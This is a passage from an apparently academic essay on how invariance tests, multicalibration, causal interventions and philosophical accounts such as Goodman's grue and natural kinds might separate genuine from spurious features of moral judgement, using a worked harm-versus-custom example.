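The search therefore replaces the choice of a partition with a choice of which predictor to treat as a bias. Unless someone chooses otherwise, this is whatever predictor ordinary training relies on, usually the strongest. That default was correct for the coloured digits because the designers had made the wrong feature the stronger predictor. Nobody has arranged moral judgements in this way. If people mostly respond to harm, so that harm is the best predictor of what they call wrong, the search will treat harm as the bias to remove.

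### Finer and coarser partitions

Alternatively, we can demand that a feature pass under many partitions instead of looking for the right one. One partition is *finer* than another, and the other *coarser*, if each environment in the first lies wholly inside one environment in the second. For example, sorting acts by region and decade gives a finer partition than sorting them by region alone.

A feature that is invariant under a finer partition is invariant under every coarser one. To see why, let C be an environment of the coarser partition, made up of the finer environments e₁ to eₖ. The average outcome in C, among cases where the feature F has the value f, is a weighted average:

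E[Y | F = f, C] = w₁ E[Y | F = f, e₁] + … + wₖ E[Y | F = f, eₖ].

Each weight is the share of those cases that lie in the corresponding finer environment, and the weights add up to 1. If F is invariant under the finer partition, all the averages on the right with a positive weight equal the same number, so the average on the left equals it too. The average also equals that number in every other coarse environment where the value f occurs, so F passes. Wu and colleagues use the same step in their Bayesian method to show that an invariant feature predicts the outcome in the pooled data exactly as it does in each environment.

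One strict test can therefore replace many lenient ones. Sorting acts by region and decade gives four environments, which we can merge to form 14 coarser partitions. If a feature passes the test across all four environments, it also passes under each of those 14 partitions.

A feature can be invariant across merged environments without being invariant across the original ones. Neither harm nor custom is invariant across the four environments in the previous section. But if we merge the northern acts of the 1990s with the southern acts of the 2010s, and merge the other two environments with each other, harm matches 75% of the time in both halves and custom 85%, so both pass. Testing several partitions one at a time isn't enough either. In the earlier example of the two survey teams, harm passed by region and would also have passed by team, but it failed once we compared the regions within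 each team's data.

Fine partitions also need a lot of data. If we divide the 10,000 acts into 100 environments, each contains about 50 harmful acts. Even if people judge harmful acts wrong at the same rate everywhere, the share observed in each environment will typically differ from that rate by about 6 percentage points, so a real difference of ten points between two environments would be hard to tell from chance.

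When data are this sparse, Wu and colleagues suggest merging similar experimental conditions into one environment. By the result above, merging can make a failing feature pass, but never the reverse. The advice also requires a standard for judging which conditions are similar, which the partition was partly meant to supply.

### When any input may define an environment

If many partitions are better than one, it is natural to ask for all of them, or at least all that we can define from the inputs, which are everything the model is given about a case except its outcome. This seems impartial, since nobody has to pick. Using only the inputs also rules out partitions built from the judgements themselves.

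The result above shows what this demand amounts to. The finest partition of this kind puts two cases in the same environment only if all their inputs are identical. A feature passes under it if any two kinds of case that share a value of the feature also share an average outcome. In symbols, with X for all the inputs,

E[Y | X] = E[Y | F].

So a feature passes only if it keeps every distinction among the inputs that affects the average outcome. Any feature that does this passes under every partition defined by the inputs, because the cases it groups together have the same expected outcome, however the partition divides them.

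Take harm and custom as the only inputs. In the pooled data, the shares of acts that people judge wrong are:

| | Breaks a custom | Breaks no custom |
|---|---|---|
| Harms someone | 94% | 35% |
| Harms nobody | 65% | 6% |

All four shares differ, so a feature has to distinguish all four kinds of act. Harm alone fails, and so does custom alone. Only the combination passes, but it fails both by region and by decade, as the previous section showed. Even if custom is spurious, it passes as part of the combination, because it carries information about the judgement that harm doesn't. In the photographs of cows and camels, the passing feature would likewise include the green background.

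This brings us back to ordinary prediction from everything available, which the invariance test was supposed to correct. Adding region and decade to the inputs doesn't help, because the feature that passes the test must then include them too, and will give different predictions for the same act in different places and periods. It may summarise local opinion very well, but its link to the judgement isn't the same everywhere.

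### Bounded classes of groups

Researchers on fairness in machine learning faced a similar difficulty and compromised by demanding a guarantee for a large but limited class of groups. One version starts from *calibration*. A predictor is calibrated if the outcome occurs in 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, and likewise for every other probability. This requirement is weak because a predictor that gives every act a 50% chance of being judged wrong meets it whenever people judge half the acts wrong.

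*Multicalibration*, which Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, credit to independent work by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, requires calibration within every group in some class H:

E[(Y − f(X)) · h(X) | f(X)] = 0, for every group h in H.

Here f(X) is the predicted probability, and h(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. A predictor might give harmful acts a 75% chance of being judged wrong and harmless acts a 25% chance. If H contains the north and the south, the predictor is multicalibrated, because people judge 75% of harmful acts wrong in each. If H also contains the 1990s, the predictor is no longer multicalibrated, because people judged 80% of harmful acts wrong in that decade.

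The example suggests that multicalibration and invariance are closely related. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that the two are equivalent for a suitable choice of H. For each environment, H must contain a function that weights every case by the ratio of how common such cases are in that environment to how common they are in the pooled data. Applying these weights to the pooled data reproduces the environment.

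They also prove that if a predictor passes for two such functions, it passes for any sum of them. This fits what we found about merging and crossing. Merging two environments amounts to taking a weighted sum of their functions, so a predictor that passes for both also passes for the merged environment. Crossing region with survey team multiplies the functions instead, so we can't infer from a pass under each separately whether the predictor passes under the combination.

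The limit from the last subsection also applies to this work. If H contains only groups defined by the inputs, the best predictor from all the inputs is always multicalibrated, so the guarantee can be too easy to meet to be worth much. Multicalibration can become impossible when H may also use the outcome. For example, if H includes a function equal to the outcome itself, the predictor would have to be right about every case, which noise in the outcome rules out.

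Kearns and colleagues show that a fairness check can miss discrimination when the class is too small. Suppose a program considers equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and approves only the black men and the white women. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, so someone who checks race and gender separately finds nothing wrong, even though the program rejects every black woman. They call this *fairness gerrymandering*, by analogy with the drawing of electoral districts. This example has the same structure as the merged partition under which both harm and custom passed.

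The problem also occurs in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that common fairness methods often satisfy the requirement for single attributes but violate it substantially for combinations of them.

Demanding fairness for every possible group wouldn't solve the problem, because any program that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues compare insisting on such groups to overfitting. They ask for fairness across a large class of groups defined by chosen protected attributes, such as race and gender, and require the class to have a bounded *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how flexibly a class of rules can divide up data. With that bound and enough data, a program that is fair to all these groups in the sample will be close to fair to them in the wider population.

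Checking all the groups is computationally hard in the worst case, but standard learning methods can often do it in practice. In an experiment on a dataset about communities and crime, Kearns and colleagues covered every group that a weighted score on 18 protected attributes could pick out.

This compromise helps here. If a feature passes under every partition in a rich class, its success is much harder to explain as an accident of one division. The bound also excludes groups that somebody drew after seeing the mistakes. But choosing the class involves at least three assumptions.

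The most obvious is the list of protected attributes. Race and gender are on it and month of birth isn't, because people have moral and legal reasons to care about unfairness by race and gender. Those reasons don't come from any statistic in the data. For moral features, the corresponding list might include culture, religion and historical period, and somebody would have to justify including them.

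The class also depends on the vocabulary we state it in. Suppose someone's basic attributes are race and *pairing*, which black men and white women have and everyone else lacks. In those terms, the program above is openly unfair on pairing. A program that approves all the men and none of the women now looks fair, since it approves half of each race, half of the people with pairing and half of those without it. This is Goodman's reversal of green and grue, applied to groups of people. With two attributes, we can avoid the problem by checking all four combinations, which are the same in either vocabulary. But eighteen yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 combinations, most of which would be empty in an ordinary dataset. The class then can't include them all, and which groups it includes depends on which attributes count as basic.

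The last assumption concerns where we intend to use the feature. Kearns and colleagues' guarantee covers new people from the same population. To extend such a guarantee to a different population, Wu, Cui and colleagues need H to contain the function that turns the old population into the new one. Choosing a class of groups therefore means predicting how new cases may differ from old ones. A class could include northish and southish acts just as it can include north and south ones, and only this prediction gives us a reason to leave out the northish and southish acts.

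### How different the environments must be

Even with a sensible class, using many partitions doesn't help if their environments are nearly alike. One of the simulations by Wu and colleagues mentioned earlier shows how an extra environment can help.

In this simulation, the outcome is always the first feature plus 0.5, with some noise. The second feature is an effect of the outcome. In the first two environments it equals the outcome plus 0.1, with noise of the same size. The best prediction from both features is then (x₁ + x₂ + 0.4)/2 in each environment, so the pair passes the invariance test, as does the first feature alone. In the third environment, the second feature also depends directly on the first, and the best prediction from both becomes (x₂ + 0.4)/2, so the pair fails while the first feature alone still passes.

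Moral judgements could easily contain such a pair. People tend to punish what they judge wrong, so punishment may be equally correlated with the judgement in every society a researcher has studied. Harm and punishment together would then pass the invariance test, although punishment follows from the judgement and doesn't explain it. To detect this, the researcher would need a society where people judge acts the same way but punish them differently. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* gives a similar warning about biology and economics, where measurements taken after the outcome can be stable without helping to produce it.

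More environments of the same kind don't provide that contrast. The same paper compares adding an identical environment with adding one in which every spurious effect has the opposite sign. Three environments of 25 cases each, including the reversed one, improved recovery of the right features more than two identical environments of 50 cases each, despite having fewer cases in total. With only one genuine feature, recovery from identical environments stayed poor at every sample size.

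*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) quantifies this need for diversity. In its main model, environments differ in how strongly the outcome shifts the spurious features. The amount of data required scales with the inverse square of that difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of cases needed.

Its sufficient condition for finding the invariant features also requires at least one more environment than there are independent spurious dimensions. Ten such dimensions require at least eleven environments, and comparing two cultures can meet the condition only if there is a single spurious dimension. Fewer environments may be enough if the spurious features vary in a more structured way, but a researcher would need a reason to expect that. Even diverse environments don't guarantee success in practice, because the paper constructs cases, under an assumption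 about computational hardness, where the data determine the answer but no efficient algorithm can find it.

Recorded variables can supply some of this diversity even if none of them is the ideal one. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognize smiling in photographs where smiling was linked to gender. Ordinary training scored 47.6% on the worst test group. Their method, which searches only among partitions that recorded variables can define, was not given gender labels. It scored 47.6% with one other annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization with environments based on gender itself scored 75.0%. This is the best case for demanding many partitions, since several imperfect divisions produced most of the improvement that the right one did. But the researchers selected the seven annotations and knew which link they wanted to break.

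Without that knowledge, even measuring diversity in the relevant sense is hard. The formal measure in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* compares how the spurious features behave in different environments, so computing it requires knowing which features are spurious. The paper offers a practical substitute, which takes the difference between each feature's highest and lowest correlation with the outcome across environments, and then the median of these differences over all features.

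When the 10,000 acts are split by region, harm's correlation with the judgement is 0.5 in both environments, while custom's is 0.6 in the north and 0.8 in the south. When they are split by decade, harm's correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and custom's stays at 0.7. Both partitions give ranges of 0 and 0.2, so the median range is 0.1 for each.

By this measure, region and decade are equally diverse, although the contrast between regions removes custom and the contrast between decades removes harm.

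## Defining environments by interventions

Region and decade have scored equally on every statistic so far. The strongest technical answer to this problem is to judge environments by how they came to differ, rather than by how they look in the data. On this view, environments are genuine if they result from changes to variables other than the outcome.

### Changes that leave the outcome alone

The method of Peters and colleagues already relies on this idea, since an outcome keeps the same relation to its direct causes when something disturbs only the rest of the system. To make this precise, describe a system with one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some random noise. An *intervention* alters one or more of these equations from outside. Suppose the outcome's equation is

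Y = 2X₁ + noise.

If someone forces X₁ to a new value, makes it vary more widely, or interferes with the effects of Y, Y will still equal 2X₁ plus the same kind of noise. So X₁ passes the invariance test, as long as no hidden variable influences both X₁ and Y. This is no longer guaranteed if someone intervenes on Y itself, for example by changing the 2 to a 3.

The researcher doesn't need to know which variables the interventions changed, only that the outcome wasn't one of them. Peters and colleagues think this can often be checked. One of their datasets comes from experiments that disabled particular genes, so the laboratory knows which gene it disabled in each. One gene's activity varied clearly more in the experimental data than in ordinary data, although nobody had disabled that gene. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer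 significant, so the second gene passed the invariance test as a predictor of the first.

Most data about moral judgements come from surveys, where nobody intervened on anything. Peters and colleagues allow a researcher to divide such data by a variable U, as long as U isn't a direct or indirect effect of the outcome. Something that happened before the outcome is a safe choice. The complete set of direct causes will still pass the invariance test, because once we know those causes, only the outcome's own effects can provide more information about it.

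This gives a principled reason to reject the worst partitions in the harm-and-custom example. Sorting acts by whether harm matches the judgement requires looking at the judgement first, so the environment label is an effect of the judgement. The label is also an effect of the judgement when acts are sorted by the judgement itself, or when Creager and colleagues' search constructs the environments.

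The condition doesn't exclude every gerrymandered partition, because Peters and colleagues let the researcher use any function of U. People's judgements don't affect an act's region or, we can suppose, the date when somebody records it. So the condition allows any label built from region and date, including northish and southish. If no function of U can make the complete set of direct causes fail the invariance test, a gerrymandered partition can only let other features pass too, and adding more partitions may rule those out. But U may itself be a direct cause of the outcome, and then the features we are studying aren't the complete set.

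### Site and year

Suppose two clinics see equal numbers of patients in each of two years. The outcome Y is whether a patient has an infection, X₁ is whether the patient met a carrier, and X₂ is whether a laboratory test is positive. Half the patients at each clinic have the infection in each year. X₁ matches Y for 80% of patients in the first year and 70% in the second, at both clinics. X₂ matches Y for 80% of patients at the first clinic and 90% at the second, in both years. Clinic and year are independent, and neither is an effect of the infection.

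These are the rates from the harm-and-custom example, so X₁ passes the invariance test if we split the data by site, X₂ passes if we split by year, and neither passes alone if we split by both.

We know how to split the clinic data because we know that contact with a carrier leads to infection, and infection leads to a positive test. The sites differ in laboratory accuracy, which doesn't affect who falls ill. The years differ in how readily contact leads to infection, perhaps because the germ changed, and this changes how the outcome comes about. So we should split by site and trust contact with a carrier as the feature.

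But we relied on medical knowledge to decide this. If we hide the names of the variables, the same data also fit a story that runs the other way:

| | X₁ → Y → X₂ | X₂ → Y → X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Site affects | how X₂ follows from Y | how Y follows from X₂ |
| Year affects | how Y follows from X₁ | how X₁ follows from Y |
| Partition that leaves the outcome's equation alone | Site | Year |
| Feature that passes under it | X₁ | X₂ |

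The two stories give the same frequency for every combination of site, year, X₁, X₂ and Y. At the first site in the first year, for example, both features match the outcome in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases under either story. Lin and colleagues' theorem concerned pooled data without environment labels. Here the researcher has two accurate labels for every case, and neither is an effect of the outcome, but the data still don't show which label leaves the outcome's equation unchanged.

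The full method of Peters and colleagues reports only the variables that all passing sets share. In every environment, half the patients have the infection, so even the empty set passes and the method would report nothing. That would avoid a mistake, but it wouldn't identify a genuine feature.

Even the rule against splitting by effects of the outcome can require the knowledge we lack. We can sort acts by whether they break a custom if customs help produce people's judgements, but not if customs result from those judgements.

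Even if we know that the interventions don't change the outcome, we still have to decide how much they may vary the environment. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) discusses a program that identifies animals in photographs taken in different weather, light and surroundings. If the range of environments is so narrow that every animal appears in its natural habitat, the background is always informative, and a program that ignores it does worse than it could. If the range includes total darkness, even the animal's appearance fails the invariance test.

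Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that an invariant feature gives the best possible predictions in the worst environment if, for every environment, the range also includes a modified version in which nothing else in the input helps to predict the outcome. For pictures of animals, a photographer can create this version in a studio by reproducing the wind and light of an outdoor picture in front of a green screen. For harm, the equivalent would be a society where customs don't help to predict what people judge wrong once harm is known, and such a society may not exist.

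### One system in two languages

To say that a change affected only variables other than the outcome, we need to know what the variables are. Goodman's reversal of green and grue has a counterpart here. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, describes two particles on a line, at positions P₁ and P₂. Each stays where it is unless something moves it. Now define

C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂.

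These two numbers contain the same information as the positions, because P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3. The laws are equally simple in the new terms, since C and D each keep their value unless something changes it. But the two descriptions disagree about which interventions change a single variable:

| | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P₁ to 0 and leave P₂ alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
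| Set C to 4 and leave D alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Moving the first particle changes both C and D, and changing C alone moves both particles.

The choice of description also affects which features pass. Suppose an outcome equals the first particle's position plus noise. If we describe the system by positions, the outcome has one direct cause, and P₁ passes by itself when interventions move the particles around. If we describe the system by C and D, the outcome equals (2C − D)/3 plus noise, so it has two direct causes, and in general neither passes alone.

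*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to linear structural equation models, a widely used family in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. It also examines whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help select the variables. According to the publication list on Caltech's *causal & statistical inference* page, a 2013 paper by Eberhardt gives an example in which the causal structure remains undetermined even after exhaustive experiments.

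One might reply that nobody can change C alone, because the particles are in different places and someone would have to move both at once by matching amounts. Spirtes agrees that no reliable mechanism could do this, since it would need a signal faster than light, so positions may be the right variables for particles. But Spirtes doubts that the reply works beyond particles. Predictions about an intervention apply even if it happens by accident. People who pass a law or prescribe a drug often don't know whether they are changing one variable or several. And psychological and social quantities, such as GDP and inflation, don't occupy separate places. Neither do harm and custom-breaking, since both are properties of the same act.

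Philosophers have a similar dispute about grue. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, defends the view that an observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but wouldn't have been grue. Similarly, if a southern act recorded before t had been recorded after t instead, it would still have been southern, but it would have been northish rather than southish.

A grue-speaker can insist instead that the emerald would still have been grue and so wouldn't have been green. Warren replies that this speaker may disagree with us about how the physical world works, and then our broader scientific theories count against the claim. Or the speaker may mean something different by "would", and then there is no real disagreement.

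This is a good answer for emeralds and northish acts, but it helps less with C and D. Someone who describes the system by C and D can agree with us about where each particle would be after any intervention, and disagree only about which interventions change just one thing.

### Which variables to change

James Woodward, a philosopher known for work on causation and intervention, has proposed criteria for choosing variables. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven. A researcher who wants to represent causes should look for variables that:

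- are well-defined targets for intervention;
- have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest;
- can in principle change independently of one another;
- satisfy the causal Markov condition, which makes each variable independent of its non-effects once we know its direct causes;
- allow causal relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible;
- have causal relationships that are stable when background conditions change;
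- produce a causal graph that accurately represents what depends on what.

Independent change doesn't distinguish the positions from C and D, because the variables in either pair can change independently. The Markov condition does distinguish them. If the two positions are independent and equally variable across many pairs of particles, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and Spirtes finds no common cause. But if the positions are also normally distributed, P₁ + P₂ and P₁ − P₂ are independent of each other, so they meet the condition as well as P₁ and P₂ do. Spirtes notes that linear systems with normal distributions always permit infinitely many such choices.

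The stability criterion is a version of the invariance test, so we can't use it to decide which background conditions to vary. Rice objects that the criteria are useful only when the aim is to represent or explain causes. That is the aim here, but Greene (2020) argues in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences* that the criteria are also hard to apply in the social sciences, where moral judgements belong.

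Dong takes a more practical approach in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. An *ideal intervention* on X overrides X's usual causes, affects Y only through X, and is independent of Y's other causes. Dong calls an intervention *well defined* for a particular study if X has a sufficiently definite effect on Y under ideal interventions and researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have. Dong presents this as a rough guide and applies it to some difficult cases, several of which resemble moral ones.

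Total cholesterol is the sum of a kind that promotes heart disease and a kind that protects against it. Raising the total therefore has no definite effect, even in a perfect experiment. Harm could have the same problem, since pain, financial loss and insult are all harms and people may judge them differently. If the mixture matters too much, Dong recommends using its components instead, though this loses some generality.

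Race is difficult for another reason. People disagree about whether it is a matter of biology, ancestry, upbringing or some combination, so they disagree about what an experimenter would have to change. There is a similar dispute about fairness. Some people think it requires equal shares, while others think shares should depend on need or effort.

Dong is more optimistic about obesity. Exercise and dieting both reduce it, but exercise may also lower mortality in other ways, so experiments using the two methods can give different results. Obesity itself may still have a definite effect, and researchers may be able to measure the side effect of exercise and subtract it. Changing a story about an act can have side effects too. If an experimenter adds that the victim didn't consent, readers may also assume that the agent had worse motives.

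Spirtes describes a further ambiguity that bears on equal treatment. Let A and B be two yes-or-no variables, and let C record whether they differ. Changing C requires changing exactly one of A and B. Suppose two workers each receive a bonus, and an experimenter wants to make their treatment unequal. One of them has to lose the bonus, but the instruction "change equality and nothing else" doesn't determine which one.

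These criteria can show that a variable has no definite effect, or at least what an experimenter still has to specify. They give no reason to prefer either harm or custom when both are reasonably well defined.

### Changing a story

In a randomized *vignette* experiment, participants read a short story about an act and say whether it is wrong. The researcher randomly chooses whether the act in each participant's version harms someone and whether it breaks a custom. The judgement can't affect the version, because the researcher assigns the version first. Random assignment also keeps the version from depending on the participant's existing opinions.

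Such an experiment could settle what the site-and-year data left open. Take the rates from that example, and suppose custom produces the judgement and harm follows from the judgement. Then, averaged over sites, 85% of participants will condemn the act when it breaks a custom and 15% when it doesn't. If custom only follows from the judgement, changing it in the story will make no difference, and both figures will be 50%. Changing harm instead will give 75% and 25% if harm produces the judgement, and 50% for both if it doesn't. Real participants might respond to both features, which the experiment could also reveal.

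The best case for defining environments by interventions is an experiment in which the researcher changes the features directly. The invariance test contributes little here, because the researcher doesn't have to find a partition in which the features happen to change. The choice of environments matters again only when someone asks whether the result would hold for other participants.

A vignette experiment measures people's moral judgements, which can be wrong. Suppose participants everywhere condemn acts that disgust them, including acts that hurt nobody. Disgust would pass an invariance test across any groups of participants, and the experiment would correctly identify it as a cause of moral judgement, but it wouldn't follow that disgusting acts are wrong.

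### Changing wrongness

To find out whether people respond to wrongness itself, we would like to change whether an act is wrong, leave everything else about it the same, and see whether their judgements change. Many philosophers think this is impossible because moral properties *supervene* on non-moral ones, meaning that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ non-morally. If so, an experimenter can make an act wrong only by changing something else, such as whether the person it affects has consented. If participants then condemn the act, they may be responding to its wrongness or just to the missing consent, and the experimenter can't separate these explanations by changing the wrongness alone.

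Using wrongness as the outcome is also a problem. Dong notes that the standard definition of a causal effect doesn't apply when two variables are logically connected. Lack of consent may be part of what an act's wrongness consists in, rather than a cause of it in the way that a germ causes an infection. Supervenience guarantees that one feature, the complete non-moral description of the act, passes under every partition. But this description includes every detail, relevant or not, so its passing wouldn't tell us what makes the act wrong.

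Moral naturalists, who hold that moral properties are natural properties, can reply that the same is true of other higher-level properties. Nobody can change the temperature of a gas without changing the motion of its molecules, yet scientists treat temperature as a cause. Dong, following Woodward, revises the definition of an ideal intervention on X so that effects on Y through the lower-level facts that make up X don't count as side effects. Under this definition, removing consent from a story could be a legitimate intervention on wrongness.

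The reply shows that supervenience alone doesn't make moral properties unsuitable for experiments. But to use the revised definition, we have to know which lower-level facts make up the property. Physicists have a settled theory of which facts make up temperature, and thermometers to measure it. Wrongness is closer to Dong's example of race, because people disagree about which facts matter.

Suppose an experimenter changes a story so that a doctor tells a dying patient a comforting lie instead of a painful truth. Someone who thinks only suffering matters will say the change made the doctor's act less wrong, and someone who thinks lying is always wrong will say it made the act worse. They could agree on every non-moral fact about the lie and its effects, so repeating the experiment wouldn't settle whether the change made the act more or less wrong.

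## Familiar, natural and simple partitions

People did not need an experiment to prefer "green" to "grue". Philosophers have said that "green" is more familiar, more natural or simpler, and a researcher could say the same in favour of "northern" over "northish". But philosophers developed these answers for predicates like colours, and the answers may not work as well when the predicates sort people and acts and the outcome is a moral judgement.

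### The record of a predicate

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People *project* a generalization when they adopt it after checking only some of the cases it covers. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often projected generalizations that use it or another predicate that applies to the same things. When two generalizations fit the evidence so far but conflict about new cases, under Goodman's rule we discard the one whose predicates are much less entrenched. People have projected generalizations that use "green" for thousands of years but have never projected one that uses "grue", so we discard "all emeralds are grue".

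The rule counts every projection people have made, including those that turned out false. Counting only the successes wouldn't separate green from grue, because before t every correct prediction that an emerald would be green would also have been correct with "grue" in place of "green". Goodman accepted that, on this view, a way of classifying things is right because it is entrenched, not the other way round.

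New predicates can inherit entrenchment. Suppose we have opened many bags from a stack and found that each held marbles of a single colour. One red marble from a new bag is then good evidence that the rest of that bag is red, although nobody has projected anything about that bag before. The predicate for the new bag inherits its entrenchment from "bagful of marbles". Similarly, a researcher could use South Sudan as an environment as soon as it became independent in 2011, because people had long projected generalizations about nations.

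Applied to partitions, the rule excludes northish and southish, and the split by whether harm matches the judgement, since nobody habitually sorts acts in those ways. It doesn't help us choose between region and decade. People have always generalized about both places and periods, so neither partition is much better entrenched than the other.

Nations, religions and languages mostly owe their records to projections within a group. After meeting a few Danes, for example, we expect the next one to speak Danish. The invariance test relies on projections across groups, where we find the same relation in several groups and expect it in the next. Nations have a record of that kind in medicine, where researchers who found that smoking goes with lung cancer in many countries could expect to find the same in another. But it doesn't follow that national borders are a good way to divide people when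 we want to know whether harm or custom explains their judgements. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, reads Goodman as claiming only that some kinds are relevant for this or that purpose, with nothing more general to say. If so, nations could be the right division for studying lung cancer but not for studying wrongness.

Entrenchment can also preserve old prejudice. People have used race and caste for centuries to project conclusions about character, and under Goodman's rule even the false conclusions count toward entrenchment. A researcher who followed the rule would sort people by race before trying something new, such as whether they answered anonymously. Race would get priority because people had often relied on it, even if their conclusions were false. Sorting by race needn't be prejudiced in itself, and it might reveal that people of every race respond to harm in the same way.

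An obvious repair is to count only successful projections and use some other argument against grue. Scorzato doubts that anyone could do the counting. They would have to weigh an experiment repeated at home thousands of times a day against one at the particle physics laboratory CERN that took twenty years to prepare. It is also unclear when a hypothesis still counts as the same one after the assumptions around it have changed.

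Successful prediction is also the wrong measure for moral features. In a society where nearly everyone condemned wives who disobeyed their husbands, the prediction that people would condemn the next disobedient wife kept coming true. That record would make disobedience a well-entrenched mark of wrongness, although it shows only that people's opinions were stable.

Scorzato also objects that the rule would favour an old theory that needs special corrections over a new one that is simple and accurate. But Scorzato concedes that past theories determine which features people record. The survey of 10,000 acts, for example, has columns for region and decade because earlier researchers found those divisions useful, so anyone who picks a partition from its columns is already choosing among entrenched ones.

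### Similarity and natural kinds

Many philosophers think Goodman got the order of explanation backwards, and that "green" has such a long record because green things really are alike. They appeal to *natural kinds*, which are groupings that reflect the structure of the world and not just human interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives fundamental particles, such as electrons, as examples.

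Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, argued that nothing is more basic to thought than our sense of similarity, and that every reasonable expectation depends on it, because we expect similar causes to have similar effects. He thought that people are born with this sense, and that evolution gives us some reason to trust it, because ancestors who grouped things in useful ways were more likely to survive and have children.

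The evolutionary argument gives us a decent reason to trust our grouping of colours, since colour helps to tell ripe fruit from unripe. Our ancestors may also have needed to tell quickly who belonged to their own group and who was a stranger. But a division can matter for survival without having anything to do with what makes acts wrong. The argument might support dividing people by group if we want to predict whom they will help, but it gives much less support to using that division to tell genuine moral features from spurious ones.

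In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes how we move from our inborn sense of similarity towards standards determined by scientific hypotheses. Sciences also revise their own kinds. Chemists regarded "phlogisticated air" as a kind until Lavoisier's work in the eighteenth century changed how they classified gases. We have no comparable science for correcting our inborn ways of dividing people for moral purposes.

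Quine also observed that the complement of a projectible predicate need not be projectible. Ravens are a kind, but the things that aren't ravens include shoes and rivers. So a partition into one group and everybody else isn't natural just because the group is. Suppose "lives in Japan" is a good predicate for projecting moral responses. "Lives outside Japan" still covers people from Peru to Norway, and differences between them can cancel out in the average, just as merging environments earlier made both harm and custom pass.

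Even a partition built only from natural groups can be gerrymandered. Scorzato points out that one can write an accurate but implausible theory using only natural kinds, by stating a crude general law and adding a long list of exceptions. The merged environments were an example of this, since region and decade are ordinary categories that someone combined in an odd way.

### Features that people can't recognize

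Quine's argument also has trouble with features that seem natural to nobody. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses pictures altered to fool image-recognition networks. In one, changes too small for a person to see led a network to label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers first assumed that such networks had relied on accidental patterns in their training data.

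Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, which Buckner describes, suggested that networks can learn features that carry over to new cases even though people can't recognize them. Networks trained only on adversarial images did well on new, ordinary photographs. When the researchers removed these features from the training data, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate on ordinary photographs.

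This shows only that a feature can be projectible without being natural to us, not that the features we find natural are bad ones. But researchers appeal to naturalness to exclude partitions that seem arbitrary to people, and the experiments weaken the case for excluding them. An algorithm that searches for environments may return two groups of acts that nobody can describe. According to Buckner, Quine's argument is only a practical reason to start from what seems similar to us, and someone who cares mainly about prediction should be willing to start elsewhere if that works better. Many birds see differences in colour that people can't, and those differences are no less useful to the birds because we can't see them.

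Buckner cautions against trusting every feature a network finds, because a feature may be an *artefact*, which predicts something but is a product of the method of observation. A lens flare shows where the light was coming from, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner has also had migraine auras, which are jagged patterns in the visual field. During a stay in Germany, they occurred only while Buckner was cycling through one forest, where sunlight flickered between the trees, so they predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it.

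One test Buckner suggests is triangulation, which means asking the same question with several methods and trusting an answer more if they agree. The partitions that Creager and colleagues' search produces may do badly on this test, because they change with the reference model, which makes them look like products of the method. But several models trained on the same acts would probably all rely on custom, the stronger predictor, so their agreement would mean little. Buckner sees a similar difficulty for networks, which is that researchers don't know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features.

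Unintelligible features are also harder to accept in ethics than in some sciences. Buckner's main scientific example is protein folding, where a network might rely on patterns that span a whole molecule and that no chemist can grasp. Correctly predicting the molecule's shape may still be enough for designing a drug. But if we tell people they did something wrong, they can ask why, and "it has a pattern that the network detects" isn't much of an answer.

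### What moral words refer to

The philosopher David Lewis used naturalness to explain what words mean, and some philosophers have extended this to moral words. For Lewis, a small number of *perfectly natural* properties, such as mass and charge, account for the real similarities between things. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these would be. Green would need a very long definition, and grue an even longer one. If people's use of a word fits several properties about equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them, which is sometimes called a *reference magnet*. Neth quotes Lewis's related remark that a charitable interpreter will credit people with a bias towards believing that things are green rather than grue.

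In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a planet much like ours, called Moral Twin Earth. Its people use "wrong" as we do, to condemn and discourage acts, but a different property guides their use of the word. In an adapted version of the example, harm guides our use of "wrong" and broken customs guide theirs. If we argued with them about whether an act was wrong, we would seem to really disagree. But if the word refers to whatever property guides its use, then "wrong" means different things on the two planets, and the argument would be a misunderstanding.

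Mark van Roojen (2006) and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) developed a reply based on reference magnets. If one property is much more natural than the others that roughly fit how the word is used, "wrong" can refer to that property on both planets. The two peoples then disagree about that property, and at least one of them is mistaken about it.

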